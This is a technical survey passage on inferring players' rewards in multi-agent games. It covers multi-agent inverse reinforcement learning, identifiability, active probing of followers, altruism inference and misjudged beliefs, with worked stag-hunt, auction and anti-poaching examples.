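The method could not have found the true game, because it learns rewards that ignore the other players' actions. Letting the reward depend on those actions wouldn't be enough, since the demonstrations never show what either driver does when the other chooses differently.

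Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, player-agnostic rationality. It requires that, for every possible policy $\pi_{-i}$ of the other players,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R^*_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\epsilon,$$

where $R_i$ is the inferred reward and $R_i^*$ the true one. Covering all opponents is the right idea, but this definition compares only how much the player can earn, not what she would do to earn it. Suppose an analyst mixes up player 1's two actions in the stag hunt, so that she gets the stag payoffs for hunting hare and the hare payoffs for hunting stag. The best she can earn against any partner stays the same, so the mistaken reward passes with $\epsilon=0$, although it predicts the wrong action almost everywhere. Adding 10 to all her payoffs changes nothing about her play but fails the test. A better standard would compare the best responses themselves.

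Fu and colleagues' main transfer test used a simulated first-price auction with four bidders whose average valuations of the item differed. After inferring the bidders' rewards, they lowered the average valuation of every bidder except player 1 by 1 and measured how much player 1 earned. One version of the method represented her reward with a neural network, while another took the auction's rules as given and learned only her average valuation. Under the cloned strategy, player 1 kept bidding as before.

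| Auction | True reward | Cloned strategy | Neural reward | Valuation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opponents | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.252 |
| Weaker opponents | 0.464 | 0.386 | 0.366 | 0.458 |

With the neural reward, the agent earned 87% of what it earned with the true reward against the original opponents, but only 79% against the new ones. Learning only the valuation raised these figures to 98% and 99%. Fu and colleagues attribute the neural network's poor transfer to ambiguity in the reward. Cloning fell short by about the same proportion in both auctions, so the neural reward transferred no better than a copy of the old strategy. The valuation-only version had just one number to learn because the analyst had supplied the formula for calculating payoffs from bids and valuations.

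They also suggest that an analyst without such a formula could watch the same agent play against different opponents, but they didn't test this.

### A second partner in the stag hunt

The stag hunt shows why this should work. (The stag hunt calculations in this section are original.) Player 1 gains $d_S$ from choosing stag over hare against a stag hunter, and $d_H$ against a hare hunter. With $\lambda=1$ and a partner who hunts stag 19.6% of the time, her choices gave only one equation, $0.196\,d_S+0.804\,d_H=-1.41$. Both the true values (1 and −2) and those of the impostor game (−1.41 for each) satisfy it.

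Now suppose she gets a second partner, who hunts stag half the time. She hunts stag 38% of the time with him, which gives log-odds of −0.5 and a second equation:

$$0.5\,d_S+0.5\,d_H=-0.5.$$

The only solution to both is $d_S=1$ and $d_H=-2$. Under the impostor game, she would still hunt stag 20% of the time with the second partner, so her play with that partner rules it out. The analyst can now predict how she would play with any partner, including one who always hunts stag.

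In a larger one-shot game, each new partner gives one equation for each of the player's actions beyond the first. If the partner has $n$ actions, $n$ partners are enough, provided that none of their strategies is a linear combination of the others. The number of partners needed grows quickly with the number of opponents. A driver in the routing game faces 4,096 combinations of the other drivers' routes, so the analyst would have to observe that driver with 4,096 different groups unless the analyst knew more about the form of the driver's payoffs.

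### Probing a follower on purpose

An analyst who takes part in the game can create this variation herself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader and a follower who play repeatedly. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower responds by softmax with a known $\lambda$. The leader knows her own payoffs and wants to learn the follower's so she can choose a better strategy.

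They distinguish exact identifiability, which means recovering the follower's reward itself, from strategic identifiability, which requires only a reward good enough for planning. They measure the second by how much the leader loses when she plans with the inferred reward instead of the true one:

$$\max_{\mu}J(\mu)-J(\hat\mu),$$

where $J(\mu)$ is her true payoff from committing to $\mu$, given how the follower will respond, and $\hat\mu$ is the strategy that looks best under the inferred reward.

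Suppose player 1 leads in the stag hunt and mistakenly thinks that player 2 gets an extra 10 whenever she hunts hare. This mistake doesn't lower her payoff, because the extra 10 wouldn't affect his choice. Mistaking the true game for the impostor is much worse. If she has always hunted stag 19.6% of the time, player 2 has done the same, and she can't tell the two games apart. Her best plan in the impostor game is always to hunt hare. In the true game, that plan would give her about 2.12, whereas if she committed to stag, he would join her 73% of the time and she would get about 2.92.

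Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can be unavoidable. In some games, if the leader sticks to a single strategy, no algorithm can guarantee with a probability above one half that her loss is below a certain positive amount, even with unlimited data. This holds whichever strategy she chooses.

Their remedy is to choose each strategy for what the response is likely to reveal. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $\psi_\mu(b)$ be the average features of the follower's action $b$ when the leader plays $\mu$. The information that one response carries about the weights is

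$$I_\mu=\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_b[\psi_\mu(b)],$$

where the covariance is over the follower's choice. This is large when the follower might plausibly choose any of several actions with very different features. If he almost always does the same thing, one more response reveals little.

The algorithm first warms up with a fixed set of exploratory strategies. In each later round, it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, picks the strategy expected to add the most information relative to what it already has, and observes the response. After $K$ such rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$ with high probability. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the worst case, so the dependence on $K$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

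However, the guarantee assumes a warm-up that grows exponentially with $\lambda$ and the size of the weights, because a follower that responds almost optimally rarely makes informative mistakes. With the values from the main experiment, the formula gives a warm-up of about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the experiments used either 50 rounds or no warm-up.

That experiment simulates patrols against elephant poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The leader chooses among 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher among 23 places. The poacher's reward has three features: how well the patrol covers a place, how valuable the place is, and the product of the two. Bergerault and colleagues compared their method, active probing, with random strategies and methods that learn from a fixed expert leader. For the original patrol objective, the best fixed-expert method did nearly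 as well as active probing. Active probing had a clear advantage when they reused the learned reward to plan for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas.

The active method also had a large advantage in a small artificial game where only one of the leader's actions reveals anything about the follower's reward. It found that action quickly, and its lead over random strategies grew with the number of uninformative actions.

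All these followers are simulated and respond honestly to each announced strategy. A real poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments might avoid a favourite spot for a while to mislead the rangers. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let a learner gather new demonstrations in multi-step games by changing its own policy. They prove that their algorithm converges, which is weaker than proving that it finds the other agent's true reward.

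### Changing the rules and changing the rivals

In games with many steps, an analyst might observe players facing new rivals or new rules for how actions lead to future states. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that these two kinds of change provide different information and that an analyst generally needs both.

When the hunters get a second day only if both hunt stag on the first, giving player 1 a new partner changes how often she reaches the second day, but not the rule for reaching it. A potential-based shaping term added to her payoff therefore leaves her choices the same with every partner. Under a different rule, such as a second day only if both hunt hare, the same addition is generally no longer a shaping term, so it can change her choices. Paying the partner to hunt stag more often changes only his policy, not the rule.

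New rules can't replace new partners either. Suppose part of player 1's payoff depends on the state and her partner's action but not on her own. If its average under the partner's policy is the same in every state, it has no effect on her choices under any rules. With $M$ states and $B$ possible actions for the partner, such a payoff has $MB$ entries, and each partner the analyst observes imposes $M-1$ conditions on them. To leave only a constant, the number of partners must be at least

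$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil.$$

With two states and two actions, the required number of partners is three. Two were enough in the one-shot stag hunt because payments that depend only on the partner's action don't affect player 1's choices in a one-shot game, though they can over several steps. Liu and Lin prove that the required number of partners, together with two sets of rules, is also sufficient if the analyst chooses them suitably.

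Assumptions about the payoffs can reduce these numbers. If a player's payoff depends on the rivals' actions only through $K$ features, $K$ replaces $B$ in the formula. Without such an assumption, a driver whose six rivals choose among four routes must be observed with at least 4,097 sets of rival policies. If her payoff is linear in the number of rivals on each route, $K$ is 4, and five sets are enough when there are at least four states. A single set of rules can then also be enough.

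### When the differences are too small

An analyst may have enough partners on paper and still learn very little, because the partners behave almost alike. In the stag hunt, the difference between player 1's two incentives is

$$d_S-d_H=\frac{L_2-L_1}{q_2-q_1},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are how often the two partners hunt stag, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are her log-odds of hunting stag with each. The true value is 3. If the partners hunt stag 19.6% and 50% of the time and the analyst sees 1,000 rounds with each, the standard error is about 0.34. If the second partner instead hunts stag 20.6% of the time, the standard error is about 11. Getting back to 0.34 would take around 1,100 times as much data.

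The problem is worse for payoffs that depend on several rivals at once. Suppose a commuter minds two particular rivals only when they are both on her road. If each rival's chance of taking the road rises by 0.1, the chance of meeting both changes by only 0.01 beyond the effects of the two separate changes. Liu and Lin prove that, when rivals choose independently, making the differences between policies ten times smaller multiplies the data needed by about 100 for measuring the effect of one rival and 10,000 for a joint effect of two. Adding more sets of rules doesn't improve this rate.

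One check of how much variation real data contain used 2,204 quarterly records of American and Southwest Airlines on 241 US routes where both carriers appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the records, so the data contain few examples of American without its rival. For three of the five ways of dividing the data into states, Southwest's behaviour varied no more between groups of routes than random sampling would produce. In the main version, even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's choices covered a range of only 8.9. Shrinking the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much data.

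Liu and Lin also have to assume that American has the same payoffs in every environment they compare. Otherwise, it might behave differently on two routes because the routes have different costs, and the analyst would mistake this for a response to Southwest.

### Altruism and what people want for themselves

Moving people between groups can also help separate what they want for themselves from what they want for others. A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may enjoy the task or care about the colleague's success. If his next colleague has no use for the ingredients, the cook will stop only if he was trying to help.

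Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give agent $i$ in a group of $n$ the reward

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, meaning what it wants for itself, and $w_i$ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has $w_i=0$, and an agent with negative $w_i$ wants the others to do badly. If everyone has $w_i=-1$, the game is zero-sum, and if everyone has $w_i=n-1$, all agents share the same reward. Agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, and each is equally altruistic towards all the others.

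Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so in a one-shot game an agent can't change what the others receive, and altruism has no effect on behaviour. Altruism matters only when an agent's action leads to a state that is better or worse for someone else. A stag hunt would fit this model only if the catch were part of the next state.

Even if the analyst knows all the altruism levels, one group's quantal response equilibrium determines the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping, as with a single agent. Seeing an agent in a second group can remove this ambiguity. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ and its first group plays as observed, and let $T'_a$ be the same for the second group. A false change to a selfish agent's reward escapes notice in both groups only if there are shaping functions $\phi$ and $\phi'$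 with

$$(I-\gamma T_a)\,\phi=(I-\gamma T'_a)\,\phi'\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

Setting both functions to the same constant always solves the equations. If these are the only solutions, the two groups determine the agent's reward up to a constant. The paper states this as a rank condition. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns, so the rank must be $2|S|-1$. The condition fails if the second group behaves just like the first.

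Observing an altruistic agent in two groups isn't enough by itself, because uncertainty about the other agents' rewards carries over to its own reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that the remaining ambiguity is a state-dependent shift, which shrinks to a constant if the analyst observes every agent in two suitable groups. In a two-player game, observing three agents in all three possible pairs can be enough.

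This seems to contradict Liu and Lin, who prove that new partners can't remove shaping, but the two papers allow different rewards. Liu and Lin leave payoffs unrestricted, so the shaping term can depend on the partner's action and adjust to any partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis don't let an agent's intrinsic reward depend on the partner's action, so the same shaping term generally can't fit two partners who lead to different future states.

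They also report that not knowing the altruism levels adds no further ambiguity under the same conditions. This requires at least that the others' intrinsic rewards vary, since an agent whose partners are equally well off whatever happens behaves the same at any level of altruism. The inferred altruism levels also depend on how the analyst compares different people's rewards. The theory assumes that everyone has the same $\lambda$. If one partner chooses twice as sharply as the analyst thinks, her inferred reward will be twice its true size, and anyone who cares about her will appear half as altruistic towards her as they are.

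The paper assumes that quantal response equilibria are unique, but the stag hunt at $\lambda=4$ has more than one. The identification results don't depend on this assumption, but it matters when an analyst changes the altruism levels to predict what a new group will do.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two Bayesian methods on random Markov games and on a version of Overcooked with antisocial cooks. One method assumes softmax choice. The other estimates the policies first and then the rewards, with only a prior belief about how close to optimal the agents are. The researchers found that agents built to be altruistic could end up working against others if the inferred rewards still mixed self-interest with altruism. With rewards inferred from several groups, the researchers could produce behaviour at levels of altruism absent from the demonstrations.

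### Players who misjudge each other

All these designs assume that players know how their new partners behave. Suppose player 1's second partner in the stag hunt hunts stag half the time, but she still expects him to do so 19.6% of the time. She then hunts stag 19.6% of the time with both partners. An analyst who assumes that she has noticed the change will infer $d_S=d_H=-1.41$ and wrongly conclude that she is playing the impostor game, which the second partner was supposed to rule out.

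Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. They instead require a variable that affects a rival's behaviour but not the player's own payoffs (an exclusion restriction). For player 1, this might be how far her partner lives from the stag's usual territory. They show that such a variable lets researchers test whether beliefs are in equilibrium.

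The stag hunt shows how. Let $B(z)$ be the chance of stag that player 1 expects when her partner lives at distance $z$. Her log-odds of hunting stag are

$$L(z)=\lambda\,\big[d_H+B(z)\,(d_S-d_H)\big].$$

With three distances, the unknown payoffs and $\lambda$ cancel:

$$\frac{L(z_3)-L(z_1)}{L(z_2)-L(z_1)}=\frac{B(z_3)-B(z_1)}{B(z_2)-B(z_1)}.$$

Suppose partners at these distances hunt stag 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. If her beliefs are correct, the ratio is 2. If she thinks the third partner hunts stag only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.33, and the analyst can tell without knowing her payoffs that at least one of her beliefs is wrong.

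The analyst still needs to know the beliefs in some situations to recover the payoffs. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* proves that the exclusion restriction is enough if the analyst also has reliable estimates of beliefs at several values of the special variable. In the example, if player 1 is right about the first two partners, her choices with them give $d_S=1$ and $d_H=-2$ (with $\lambda=1$), and her choices with the third imply that she expects 60%.

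The test can miss systematic errors in beliefs. If player 1 expects 35%, 50% and 65%, the ratio is still 2. An analyst who assumed her beliefs were correct would infer $d_S=0.25$ and $d_H=-1.25$, and would greatly underestimate how much she cares about what her partner does. Researchers can also separate payoffs from beliefs by using direct evidence on payoffs. Aguirregabiria analyses firms that may misjudge their rivals, both when researchers have data on consumer demand or costs and when they see only the firms' choices.

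In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) model teammates who don't initially know each other's goals. The analyst lists the reward functions a teammate might have, called profiles. Each player starts with a probability for each profile and updates it by Bayes's rule after seeing what the teammate does. The analyst then infers each player's reward with single-agent maximum-entropy learning, simulating the teammate according to the player's current beliefs.

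When a player learns about her partner, her changing expectations can provide the variation that would otherwise require a second partner. Suppose player 1 initially thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag 80% of the time or 20% of the time. She expects stag with probability 0.5 and hunts it herself 38% of the time. After seeing him hunt stag twice, she expects it with probability 0.76 and hunts it 57% of the time. Her two frequencies, 38% and 57%, are enough to recover $d_S$ and $d_H$.

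But the analyst has to get the agent's beliefs right. If the two partner types the agent has in mind hunt stag 60% and 40% of the time, the same two observations raise her own rate of hunting stag only to about 40%. An analyst who assumed 80% and 20% would infer $d_S\approx-0.28$ and $d_H\approx-0.72$, and wrongly conclude that she prefers hare even when her partner hunts stag.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task with two players. When the list of profiles included ones close to the teammates' real goals, the method recovered rewards similar to the true ones, whether or not the players knew their teammates. But the reward learning did not converge when the list included profiles with the opposite goals.
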